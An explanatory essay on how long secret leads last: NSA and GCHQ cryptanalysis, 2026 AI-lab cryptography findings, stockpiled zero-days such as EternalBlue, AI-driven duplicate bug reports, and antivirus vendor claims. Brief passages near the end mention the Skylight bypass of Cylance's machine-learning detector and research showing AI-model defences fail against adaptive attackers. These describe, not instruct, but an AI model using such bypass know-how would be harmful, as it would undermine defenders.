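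Skipjack, the cipher inside Clipper, is harder to interpret. Within a year of the NSA releasing the design in 1998, open researchers had an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds that was faster than trying every key. Blaze thinks such narrow but apparently solid resistance suggests very sophisticated methods of designing and analysing ciphers, which civilians were only beginning to match. The designers could instead have been lucky.

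The table gives the approximate leads over the open literature.

| Discovery | Known in secret by | Found in the open | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| General idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 (GCHQ) | 1976 | 6 years |
| A system like RSA | 1973 (GCHQ) | 1977 | 4 years |
| Key agreement over an open line | 1974 (GCHQ) | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 (IBM) | 1990 | At least 16 years |
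| Linear cryptanalysis | Apparently not known | 1993 | None |
| Flaw in SHA | 1995 (NSA) | 1998 | At least 3 years |

These dates are weak evidence that the lead shrank steadily from sixteen years to three. A sixteen-year lead was unusual even in the 1970s, when GCHQ's leads were two to six years. The median of the five positive leads is four years.

The table also exaggerates any decline, because a lead is included only after outsiders have caught up and the holder has admitted to having been first. When Schneier was writing in 2004, a lead that began in 1974 could have lasted 30 years and still have come to light, but one that began in 1995 could have come to light only if it had lasted nine years or less. Any long leads from the 1990s would have been missing, and some may still continue today.

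The growth of public cryptography research is better evidence that the lead shrank. Schneier recalls that when the government asked for a cipher in the 1970s, IBM submitted the only serious entry. When the government asked for a successor to DES in 1997, it got 15 entries from ten countries.

### What insiders said about the gap

People inside the NSA noticed the change early. An internal paper from the winter of 1989, which the agency later released with redactions, presents a dialogue between a "liberal", who favours sharing cryptographic technology with other countries, and a "conservative", who opposes it. Blaze points out that both accept that public expertise was developing rapidly. The conservative seems to think the agency's mathematical advantage was shrinking, and relies more on the large gap between what outsiders knew in theory and what they put into use.

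The released parts of the paper contain no figure, and its speakers are invented, but the NSA wrote it for its own staff and had little reason to try to impress the public. Blaze himself guessed in 2008 that the agency still had a large lead in work that interests few civilians, such as decoding unknown radio signals, but that researchers working in the open had become serious competitors in cryptography.

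In 2010, Brian Snow, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, said on the same conference panel as Hellman that the NSA was still ahead by "a small handful of years, on average", as Waters reports. According to IT World Canada's *Former NSA tech chief*, Snow also said that the gap had been huge in the 1980s and acknowledged that the agency had been losing ground for 20 years. Snow was speaking personally, and about cryptography rather than the software flaws that the NSA also keeps secret.

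Shamir, another panellist, was not convinced. The NSA had declassified the titles of its technical papers up to 1983, and Shamir had found none on public-key cryptography, which suggested that the agency had been behind. Snow replied that people who invent things in parallel don't always use the same terms. His point has some merit, since GCHQ called its version "non-secret encryption". But GCHQ had revealed that name in 1997, so Shamir could have looked for it.

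Nobody outside the agency can settle the argument. If "a handful" means five years, Snow was saying that by about 2015 outsiders would know what the NSA knew in 2010. Checking this would require a list of what the NSA knew in 2010 and the date when outsiders discovered each item. Outsiders know the dates of their own discoveries but don't have the list, so the actual lead might have been a fifth of what Snow claimed or five times as long. In 2004 Schneier guessed that academics were perhaps "a couple of years behind", but said in the same essay that no one knew whether the gap was one year or ten.

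The NSA, on the other hand, could check the claim quite easily. "We cheat," Snow said, meaning that the agency reads what academics publish and does not publish its own research. Its staff can check which of their secret results have since appeared in journals. That makes Snow a better witness than General Groves or the CIA analysts of the 1940s, who were guessing at a programme they couldn't see. People with access to secrets made worse estimates in the nuclear case, but access should help in cryptography because insiders can see both the secret and the published research.

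The NSA can read the open literature, but it can't see everything that Russian or Chinese codebreakers keep secret, so it may be ahead of academics without being ahead of its adversaries. To express the lead its unpublished results give it in years, the agency also has to guess how fast open research will progress.

The NSA can hardly fall behind open research for long, because it can read what outsiders like Matsui publish and catch up as soon as it understands the paper. Outsiders may need years to rediscover what the NSA keeps secret. Its average lead over open research would therefore be positive even if its mathematicians were no better than anyone else's. "We are still ahead" is a very safe claim for such an agency, and isn't very informative unless the agency also says by how many years.

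### AI laboratories and secret cryptanalysis in 2026

By 2026 AI developers had cryptographic secrets of their own, though at first they published what they found. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using one of the company's AI models had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and had found a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Neither result affected systems in use. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the model found the weakness in about 60 hours, working largely on its own.

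In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had made it cheaper to forge RSA signatures and break RSA keys at 1024 bits, an outdated key size. Keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

Meanwhile, outsiders were trying to work out what the laboratories had not published. In October, Birch considered why a large batch of mathematics papers from OpenAI contained no cryptography. By the end of November, a laboratory was rumoured to have broken RSA-2048, and Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was reviewing such claims, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*.

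On 2 December the NSA (2026) confirmed, without giving details, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It called these, alongside quantum computing, a "significant threat", and urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA and two other US government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The two messages are compatible, since replacing cryptography takes years, but outsiders can only guess how many years are available.

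Some weeks earlier, the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report. Faisal (2026), who summarises the report in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied it.

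VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports that the laboratories were asked to pause and says it is unclear whether all of them complied. According to the article, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

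Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account on 5 December, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Researchers at the two companies had "separately found weaknesses" in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the findings did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected systems or mention a pause, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

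This secrecy may be prudent, but it prevents outsiders from measuring any lead. The companies named no adversary, saying only that "American labs are not the only research labs", and did not say how long any lead might be. If a foreign laboratory publishes the same weaknesses in 2028, outsiders won't be able to calculate how long the lead lasted unless the companies reveal when they made their own discoveries.

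The companies' actions are more informative. They now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. They may be cautious or want to set an example, but they are evidently unwilling to rely on a lead of several years for their own security.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, had argued the day before that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or "a handful of AI laboratories". She favours care in disclosing dangerous results but opposes slowing the research, because that would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The two AI companies cite her argument with approval, and they want to continue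 the research.

The history gives the argument some support. Outsiders reproduced GCHQ's discoveries within two to six years without access to them. They took much longer to rediscover differential cryptanalysis, but very few people were doing open research in cryptography then. The strongest recent evidence is that two companies independently found weaknesses within a few months of each other. But they may have found different weaknesses, and both have some of the best models in the world, so their timing is a poor guide to how soon a laboratory with weaker models would find them. The announcements may also speed up rediscovery, much as the correction to SHA did. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and publicly singled out RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography as the systems to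 worry about.

Goldwasser's argument does not address theft, however. A rival that would need at least five years to find a weakness might steal it in one, and a pause would leave less to steal. But a pause would also mean that defenders know less about what needs replacing. Which risk is greater depends on how well the laboratories can guard their results and how close their rivals are. Neither the government nor the companies have published an estimate of either.

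Even an accurate estimate of the lead would be only partly reassuring in cryptography. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can. If an adversary records a message sent in 2026 that must stay secret for ten years, a three-year lead protects it for only three years. Moving to new cryptography in 2027 will not protect the copy the adversary already has.

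## Secret software flaws: independent discovery and theft

The NSA also keeps secret some of the software flaws it finds. Outsiders can judge how long this kind of lead lasts much better than they can in cryptography, because when somebody else finds a flaw and reports it, the software's maker usually publishes a fix. Researchers can therefore count how many flaws in a secret collection other people later found.

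### What "nobody but us" claims

Much of the US government runs Windows, and an adversary's army may too. If the NSA finds a flaw in Windows, it can use the flaw to break into foreign computers, or it can tell Microsoft, which will fix it for everyone, including the NSA's targets. The agency's answer to this dilemma is an approach called "nobody but us", or NOBUS. According to Buchanan's *Nobody But Us*, the United States tries to block every form of interception except those so complex, hard or inaccessible that only it can use them.

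Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, thought the agency had no legal or ethical duty to get some weaknesses fixed, such as one in encryption that takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit. According to Healey (2016), who studied the government's policy with graduate students at Columbia University, the NSA was more likely to keep a flaw if it was "not usable by anyone but us".

A claim to hold a secret software flaw is a claim to be ahead of everyone at once. It includes the capability and the event that would end the lead, but not how long the lead will last, so nobody can calculate the ratio of the lead's actual length to its claimed length. The claim does have a failure rate, which is the share of such flaws that somebody else acquires each year.

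Hayden's example is unusually favourable to the NSA, because few rivals could afford the computers needed to exploit the flaw. The only real obstacle to exploiting most software flaws is finding them. The NSA knows how hard its own staff worked to find a flaw, but it can infer little from that about how many other people are looking at the same code.

### A private stock of 207 exploits

The best evidence about the kind of flaws that agencies keep comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The study examined the records of a private group, given the pseudonym BUSBY, that finds zero-days and writes exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so its stock of flaws probably resembles an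 intelligence agency's.

The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart looked for signs that the flaws had become public, such as security fixes or posts on mailing lists. By March 2016, 83 of the exploits (40%) relied on flaws that were public, including eight that BUSBY had disclosed itself. BUSBY added exploits throughout the period, so other people had only had a year or two to find some of the flaws. The 40% is therefore not the chance that somebody will find a flaw held for 14 years.

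To get a yearly rate, Ablon and Bogart split the period into one-year windows, discarded the exploits already public at the start of each, and calculated what share of the rest became public during it. The median was 5.76%, the figure people usually quote, generally as 5.7%. But the median is a poor choice here because discoveries come in bursts, and a few bad years can raise the average without affecting the median. With 90-day windows the median was 0.87%, which would add up to only about 3.5% over a year. With 30-day windows it was zero, which would imply that exploits never become public.

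The same study's data on how long flaws stay secret suggest a yearly discovery rate more than twice as high. For 127 of the exploits, Ablon and Bogart estimated how long the flaw stayed secret, treating those still secret in 2016 as having lasted at least that long. The median life was 5.07 years and the average 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws were public within about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. If the risk of discovery is constant, as their model assumes, an average life of 6.9 years means that others find about 13.5% of the remaining flaws each year (1 − e^(−1/6.9)). A rate of 5.7% a year would give an average life of about 17 years, so the study's two best-known figures are inconsistent.

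The true rate for BUSBY's stock probably lies between 5.7% and 13.5%. The higher figure excludes flaws in abandoned products and flaws that programmers had unknowingly removed while rewriting code. Apparently no one else had found most of these, so including them would lower the rate.

Ablon and Bogart also tried to find out which flaws last longest. They found no statistically significant differences in lifespan by type of flaw, operating system, type of exploit, or whether the code was open or closed source, but their sample was small enough to miss real differences. The data therefore give little help to an agency that wants to keep only the flaws nobody else will find.

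### Duplicate reports of published flaws

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead examined flaws that people had reported so that they could be fixed. Of 2,679 records of serious flaws in four widely used pieces of software, 12.7% had reports from at least two separate parties, though the rate varied a great deal between products.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
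|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

These are corrected figures. The July 2017 version of *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) reported that 15% to 20% of a sample of more than 4,300 flaws were independently discovered at least twice within a year. It also suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. The team then found that many of the Chrome "duplicates" were automatic reports from Google's testing system or repeat reports from the same person. The October revision removed these reports and dropped the calculation about government flaws.

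The corrected rates could still be too low. Once a fix is out, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the count covers only the time between the first report and the fix. Someone connected with OpenSSL told the team that this period could be as short as seven days. The records were also incomplete. Two groups independently found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but the project credited only one of them in its records.

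Other problems push the rates up. Herr and colleagues acknowledge that some discoveries may not have been independent, because researchers follow one another's work and look where others have found flaws. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report.

### Why the two studies disagree

The estimates differ mainly because the studies looked at different flaws. BUSBY's specialists chose flaws that would make useful exploits, often after examining code in depth. Anyone could report flaws in Chrome and Android, and Google's own automatic tools also found some, so the reports would have included many flaws that were easier to find. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, suggest that the kind of flaw affects how often more than one person finds it. Researchers reported 16.9% of its most severe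 flaws more than once, but 28.1% of those one grade lower.

The studies also counted discoveries by different groups. Ablon and Bogart could see only whether a flaw in BUSBY's private stock became public. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw. Neither study measured how often two intelligence agencies secretly hold the same flaw, which is what the NSA most needs to know. Ablon and Bogart used public discovery as a stand-in for this and called that a weak assumption.

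The choice of statistic also widened the gap between the studies. Herr and colleagues found the difference between their results and the RAND study's yearly rate of 5.8% striking. But RAND's average flaw life of 6.9 years gives a yearly rate of 13.5%, very close to Herr and colleagues' overall 12.7%. Although the agreement may be partly a coincidence, because the flaws and periods are so different, the studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest.

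Herr and colleagues published their data, but RAND kept its data secret. Flashpoint, a company that maintains its own database of flaws, objects that nobody can therefore check RAND's result. To show how strongly the choice of data affects the answer, it assembled a public set of Microsoft flaws, including one that nine researchers had found. The criticism is fair, but a study of secret flaws can hardly publish its data, and public data can't easily replace them.

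### From a yearly rate to a stock of flaws

If others find a share *r* of the secret flaws each year, the share still secret after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. With a stock of *n* flaws, the chance that others find at least one within a year is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*, if the discoveries are independent. The table applies these formulas to the rates from the two studies. The comparison is only illustrative, because the rates describe different populations, and Herr and colleagues' figures are shares of flaws reported twice before a fix, not true yearly rates.

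| Yearly rate | Basis | Time until others have found half the stock | Chance that others find at least one of 20 flaws in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart, median year | 12 years | 69% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all four products | 5 years | 93% |
| 13.5% | Ablon and Bogart, average life | 5 years | 94% |
| 20% | Close to Herr and colleagues' rate for Android | 3 years | 99% |

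Even at the lowest rate, 5.7% a year, a claim that nobody else will find a flaw is much less reliable when it covers a whole stock. The claim would be right about 94% of the time for a single flaw over a year, but with 20 flaws, the chance that someone else finds at least one is more than two-thirds. Healey estimated in 2016 that the US government held dozens of zero-days and added perhaps fewer than ten a year, far below the hundreds or thousands that many experts had assumed. With 50 flaws, the chance that someone else finds at least one within a year would be 95%.

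In practice the discoveries are correlated. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when one flaw becomes public, others search the same part of the code for more. An agency that knows of several secret flaws in one product may therefore lose none of them for some years and then lose several at once. For a given average rate, this makes losses in any particular year less likely but larger when they happen.

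Counts of public rediscovery also omit flaws that foreign agencies find and keep secret, which may be the most important failures of the "nobody but us" assumption.

### EternalBlue and theft

Neither study counts theft, which can end a lead even if nobody else would have found the flaw. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project shortened the American lead in the same way. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. The first batch contained 15 exploits, and several appeared to use zero-days in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet that many American companies relied on. Some people suspect the group was Russian.

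The most important of the stolen tools was EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows and let an intruder spread quickly between computers on the same network. The NSA had reportedly used it for five years without telling Microsoft. Buchanan recounts that one employee compared it to "fishing with dynamite", and another warned that the whole Defense Department would be vulnerable if the tool got into the wrong hands.

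After the NSA learned that the Shadow Brokers had access to its data, somebody, probably the agency itself, warned Microsoft. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. Many organisations still hadn't installed the fix in May, when other hackers used EternalBlue in a worm called WannaCry. It infected hundreds of thousands of unpatched computers and forced shutdowns across Britain's National Health Service. If the Shadow Brokers already had EternalBlue when they first appeared, the NSA had lost its lead at least seven months before the fix came out.

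The NSA's bet that others would not independently discover its secret flaws was defensible. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, a flaw has about a 75% chance of staying secret for five years. At 13.5% the chance is about 48%, and at 20% it is 33%. As far as the public record shows, nobody else found the flaw behind EternalBlue independently, and the NSA lost its lead because its own security failed. Theft can also end the lead on many flaws at once. In 2017 WikiLeaks published a collection of the CIA's hacking tools, so two American agencies had lost control of secret tools within about a year. Two cases are too few to give a yearly rate of theft, but they show that the total rate at which agencies lose secret flaws must be higher than the rediscovery rate.

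A rival can also take over a capability where it is in use. In 2008 somebody altered the code in Juniper's network equipment so that anyone who knew a secret about certain numbers in it could read encrypted traffic. Buchanan thinks the NSA was probably responsible, although Juniper denies making the change at the agency's direction. The back door was useless without the secret, so it should have been an ideal case of "nobody but us". But in 2012 an unknown party, quite likely a foreign intelligence service, replaced the numbers with its own. If Buchanan is right, the NSA had made it possible for a rival to spy on Juniper's customers, who included the US government.

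### Whether to keep flaws or disclose them

Defenders of keeping flaws secret argue that American agencies and their rivals may be looking for different flaws. Dave Aitel, a former NSA security scientist, and Matt Tait argued that there was "no clear evidence" that the zero-days used by Russia and China overlap with those of American agencies. Clary (2017) quotes them in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* and adds that RAND's figures may therefore overstate the danger from foreign agencies. But both sides hide their stocks, so even a large overlap would leave little public evidence.

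The stolen NSA tools provide a little evidence about independent discovery. According to Herr and colleagues, one of five serious flaws in the leak had already been fixed after somebody was found using it. They warn against reading much into this 20% rate, since nobody knows how the leaked flaws compare with the rest of the NSA's stock. The earlier user might also have been the NSA itself.

Ablon and Bogart offer a different argument for keeping flaws secret. Disclosure achieves little if software contains many flaws, because an attacker can find another, and it also achieves little if flaws are very hard to find, because a rival is unlikely to find the same one. The first half of this argument also weakens the case for secrecy, because an agency that can easily find another flaw loses little by disclosing one. Ablon and Bogart suggest that an agency may need only a few spare flaws for each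 product and could report similar ones to the maker. They also present the opposing view that any chance of an adversary finding a flaw may justify disclosure if the consequences would be severe enough.

EternalBlue shows why the harm from losing a flaw matters as well as the chance of losing it. The flaw may have been worth keeping for the intelligence it produced, which one NSA employee called "unreal", and Buchanan says outsiders can't judge the decision without knowing what that intelligence was worth. But the harm from losing it fell largely on hospitals and other organisations that had no say in the decision. A low yearly rate of discovery is less reassuring for a flaw in software that almost everyone uses than for one in a product used mainly by the target. Healey makes a similar distinction about the first Shadow Brokers release, finding it understandable that the NSA had kept flaws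 in a Chinese firewall that few Americans used, but saying it "almost certainly" should have told Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet about the flaws in their products.

In January 2014 President Obama had already made disclosure the default for American agencies and required them to argue for any exception before a board chaired by the White House. Clary thinks that RAND's results weaken the case for further reform, because a process that weighed the interests fairly might still disclose very few flaws. However, Healey found that under the policy adopted in 2010, nobody regularly reviewed a flaw once an agency had permission to keep it secret. That is hard to defend, because even at the lowest rate in the table, other people would have found about a quarter of the flaws that only the agency knew about at first after five years.

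### AI tools and duplicate discovery

The rates in both studies predate the use of AI models to find large numbers of real flaws. In 2026 Willy Tarreau, who works on the security list for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, said the list was getting five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. He said that different people using AI tools were also reporting the same flaws every day, which had "never happened before" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

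If "every day" means at least one duplicate a day, at least 10% to 20% of the reports were duplicates. That rate is no higher than those Herr and colleagues found for browsers and phones years earlier, but it was new for the kernel.

Since May, the Linux kernel documentation has told anyone who finds a flaw with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, "often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, called AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", as Slashdot reported. This is the opposite of "nobody but us". Torvalds also had a practical reason to send reports elsewhere, because the mailing list was overwhelmed. But Tarreau had described the same duplication a month earlier, and the developers could see the reports arriving.

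A hacking contest held in Berlin that month gives a rough idea of how often people secretly hold the same flaw. At Pwn2Own, teams win prizes by demonstrating flaws they have kept secret. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports 47 unique zero-days from the contest. The targets included three AI coding tools, Codex, Claude Code and Cursor. Trend Micro, the security company behind the contest, describes ten successful attacks on these tools, three of which used flaws that somebody had already found. Ten attacks are too few for a reliable rate, and the tools were new and very popular targets. The result also doesn't show that AI tools caused the overlap.

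More people are looking for flaws. The programme that runs the contest received 450% more submissions than a year earlier, and Childs, who works for it, told Security Point Break (2026) that this was because researchers were using AI to find flaws and write their entries. The figure doesn't show how many submissions were duplicates, but more searching makes rediscovery more likely. If the chance of somebody finding a particular flaw within a year is 5.7%, a tenfold increase in the number of equally good, independent searchers would raise it to 44% (1 − 0.943¹⁰). Others would then find half of a stock of secret flaws in a little over a year instead of twelve.

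The real increase is probably smaller, because people who use the same tools on the same code mostly repeat one another's work. The duplicates are evidence of this. Flaws that popular tools can find may now stay secret for only days, while flaws the tools miss could stay secret as long as before, until a better model exposes many of them at once. The NSA could test the flaws it keeps secret by running widely available AI tools on the same software. It should assume that others can find any flaw the tools find, but a rival might already know about a flaw they miss, or the next model might be able to find it.

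## Security vendors' claims and who sets the test

Few organisations search for secret flaws themselves. Most buy security products, and the companies that sell them often claim to be ahead of attackers. Their usual evidence is a detection rate, the share of malicious files or actions that a product recognised in a test. In 2018 the American company Cylance went further, telling customers that its product could stop malicious software an average of 25 months before the software appeared.

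### What a detection rate leaves out

A detection rate depends on which files the testers use. In 2017 an engineer compared Cylance's product with its competitors' on 48 files that Cylance had supplied as malware samples. Cylance's product flagged all 48, and the others missed some. But nine of the files looked harmless, and further checks found malware in only two of them, according to SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry*. Cylance's product had therefore flagged seven harmless files, and a program that flagged every file would have had the same perfect score. SecurityWeek puts the false positive rate at just over 14.5% (7 out of 48), but that rate is normally the share of harmless files that a product flags, which here was seven out of seven.

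Cylance said that it alters known malware so that products can't simply recognise it from earlier sightings, and that the alteration sometimes breaks the malware. That may well be true, but the test was misleading whether or not Cylance meant it to be.

False alarms matter because nearly all the files on a computer are harmless. Suppose a company's staff open 100,000 new files in a week and ten are malicious. A product that detects 99% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless files will probably catch all ten, but also raise about 1,000 false alarms. A vendor can usually raise its detection rate by accepting more false alarms, so the detection rate means little on its own. In a December 2015 test by the laboratory AV-TEST, Cylance's product raised 26 false alarms against a group average of three. These figures come from *Thoughts on comparative testing* (2016) by Sophos, a competitor that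 chose which results to mention.

The age of the samples matters too. If malware has been circulating for a month, a vendor has probably sent out an update that recognises it, so a high score shows only that the vendor keeps up with known malware.

Testers can also use only malware that somebody has noticed. Bouwman and colleagues (2020) compared the threat-intelligence feeds of two leading vendors and found almost no overlap. These feeds are paid lists of the internet addresses, files and other traces that attackers leave. If two vendors each drew 1,000 traces at random and had 30 in common, the total would be about 33,000 (1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 30), and each vendor would be seeing 3% of it. Real vendors watch different customers and regions, so this calculation is only a rough guide. But a vendor that claims to stop 99% of threats can only mean the threats it knows about.

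### Cylance's 25 months

Cylance argued that most independent tests favoured older companies, whose products relied partly on lists of known malware. Its own product used a machine-learning model to judge whether an unfamiliar file was malicious. The British laboratory SE Labs tested a version whose model was built in May 2015. It kept the product offline so that it could not update, and in early 2018 exposed it to malware that had appeared since the model was built. SE Labs' *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018) reports that the product stopped 43 of 45 samples. The samples were five variants from each of nine well-known families, including WannaCry, the worm that used the NSA's stolen EternalBlue tool.

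SE Labs called its measure "predictive advantage", the time between the creation of the model and the first sighting of the malware. It ranged from 11 to 33 months and averaged 25.

The test gave Cylance good evidence that its software had learned something general about malware. A product that relied only on a list of known files could not have recognised files created after its makers compiled the list. SE Labs collected the samples itself, showed them to Cylance only after the test, and says it left out no bad results. The product also had to work offline, which put it at a disadvantage. Three later models gave similar results, so the findings did not depend on a lucky choice of the May 2015 model.

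But Cylance sponsored the test and chose the models. No competitor's product took part, so the result can't show that Cylance was ahead of the rest of the industry. A product that recognises one variant of a malware family will often recognise the others, so the 45 samples amount to something closer to nine independent ones. SE Labs found no false alarms, but it downloaded only 50 popular applications and visited only 50 popular websites, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2% or 3% on new downloads.

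The 25 months also depends on the age of the malware SE Labs chose, not on how well the product worked. Each figure is the date of the sample minus the date of the model, and SE Labs lists one for all 45 samples, including the two that the product failed to stop. The average of the full list is 25.3 months. With the same detection rate, the "advantage" would have been about 11 months if SE Labs had picked only malware from spring 2016, and 33 months if it had picked only malware from February 2018. The measure is unfair to Cylance in one respect. The test finished 34 months after the model's creation, so no product could have scored much above 33, and the old model might have gone on recognising new malware for longer.

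In another respect, the dating makes Cylance look better. SE Labs describes Petya, one of the nine families, as an attack from early 2016, less than a year after the model. But it dated each variant separately, so its five Petya samples are counted as appearing 25 to 29 months after the model.

Cylance's marketing went further than the test. In its announcement, Cylance (2018) said it could protect organisations from "threats which will not exist for years to come", and that customers could neglect updates for over two years and still be safe from all the families tested. Cylance did not mention the two misses. In a later sales sheet, it wrote that the Cerber family "appears" in February 2018, by which time Cylance's users "had been protected for 33 months". One of SE Labs' Cerber samples dates from December 2016, which would make the lead 19 months.

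### An attacker who studies the product

On 18 July 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced that it could get most malware past Cylance's antivirus product. Its method worked on all of the top ten malicious programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the reported success rate at about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests, and says an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

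Loeb (2019) points out in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight had not warned Cylance before publishing. Three days later, BlackBerry, which by then owned Cylance, said that the problem was "not a universal bypass as reported", but a technique that got past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances (BlackBerry, 2019). It had already fixed the part of the product that runs on its own servers, and promised a new version for customers' computers within days. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop Skylight's particular method, but was unsure whether it would stop similar ones.

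BlackBerry was right that a method with a 50% or 85% success rate is not universal. The difference matters little to a customer, because an attacker whose first file fails can try another. Cylance also said in its response that AI models are "living models" that need periodic retraining. This is sensible, but fifteen months earlier it had told customers they could do without updates for over two years.

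If Cylance's average lead of 25 months is read as a forecast made in April 2018, it would have lasted until May 2020. Skylight showed in July 2019, fifteen months into that period, that an outsider could already get past the product, so the actual lead was at most about 60% of the claimed one. It may have been much shorter, since a criminal who had found such a method earlier would have kept it secret. Cylance could fairly object that the 25 months described malware already in circulation, not attacks aimed at its own product. But it didn't make that distinction in its advertising, and customers care about both.

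SE Labs and Skylight got such different results because they tested against different opponents. The people who wrote the malware in SE Labs' sample had finished their work before the test began, and may never have tried it against Cylance's product. Skylight studied the product to find its weaknesses. A test on past malware can't measure how well a product withstands that kind of opponent, however recent or numerous the samples, because the samples don't change in response to the product.

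An attacker who learns nothing from failure can still gain a lot from repeated attempts. Suppose a product has a 43 in 45 chance of detecting any new malicious file, as in SE Labs' test, and an attacker buys a copy and privately tries 50 different files. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 90% (1 − (43/45)⁵⁰). The attacker then uses a file that got through, and the vendor never sees the rest. Real results are not independent, since a product may catch 50 similar files for the same reason. But a real attacker also learns from each failure, which makes success more likely.

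Defences for AI models have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that published defences did far worse than their developers had reported when attackers adapted to them.

### Who pays and who may publish

Buyers mostly see the test results somebody wanted them to see. Sophos says Cylance toured the industry with a live demonstration in which Cylance's product got near-perfect scores and competitors did badly. At one event in Las Vegas, a Sophos customer asked to see the settings and found that important default protections had been switched off in the Sophos product. Sophos says its product won once these were switched back on.

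Sophos then published a video of its own comparison. Cylance contacted the reseller that had supplied the copy of Cylance's software and cited the licence. The reseller feared a lawsuit, so Sophos took the video down. Sophos also asked a testing company, MRG Effitas, to compare the two products on very new malware. Sophos blocked 97% of it and Cylance 91%. The public would probably never have heard about the test if Sophos, which ordered it, had lost.

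This kind of selection can make a product look better than its rival even if nobody cheats. If two products are equally good, each has an even chance of winning a fair comparison. A vendor that commissions five such comparisons and publishes only its wins has a 97% chance of at least one win to publish (1 − 0.5⁵).

Other vendors have tried to control what testers publish. CrowdStrike, one of the largest security companies, sued the testing company NSS Labs in 2017. CrowdStrike had refused to take part in a public test and had forbidden NSS Labs to use its software, and it accused the laboratory of getting a copy through a reseller. It also called any results "incomplete and materially flawed", as SecurityWeek reported. But the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives says it will publish its tests regardless of a product's licence terms.

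But AV-Comparatives doesn't publish all its results either. It named the nine products that passed a 2026 certification test and said that it doesn't list those that fail, which get private feedback (AV-Comparatives, 2026). Readers therefore can't tell how many products failed, if any.

Retests cause a milder version of the problem. Part of Cylance's product failed to start in an NSS Labs group test in 2018, which hurt its position. Cylance fixed the fault and submitted a new version for testing by the same method (Dhanraj, Valle and colleagues, 2018). That was reasonable because customers would get the repaired version, but a vendor whose product got lucky the first time has no reason to ask for a retest.

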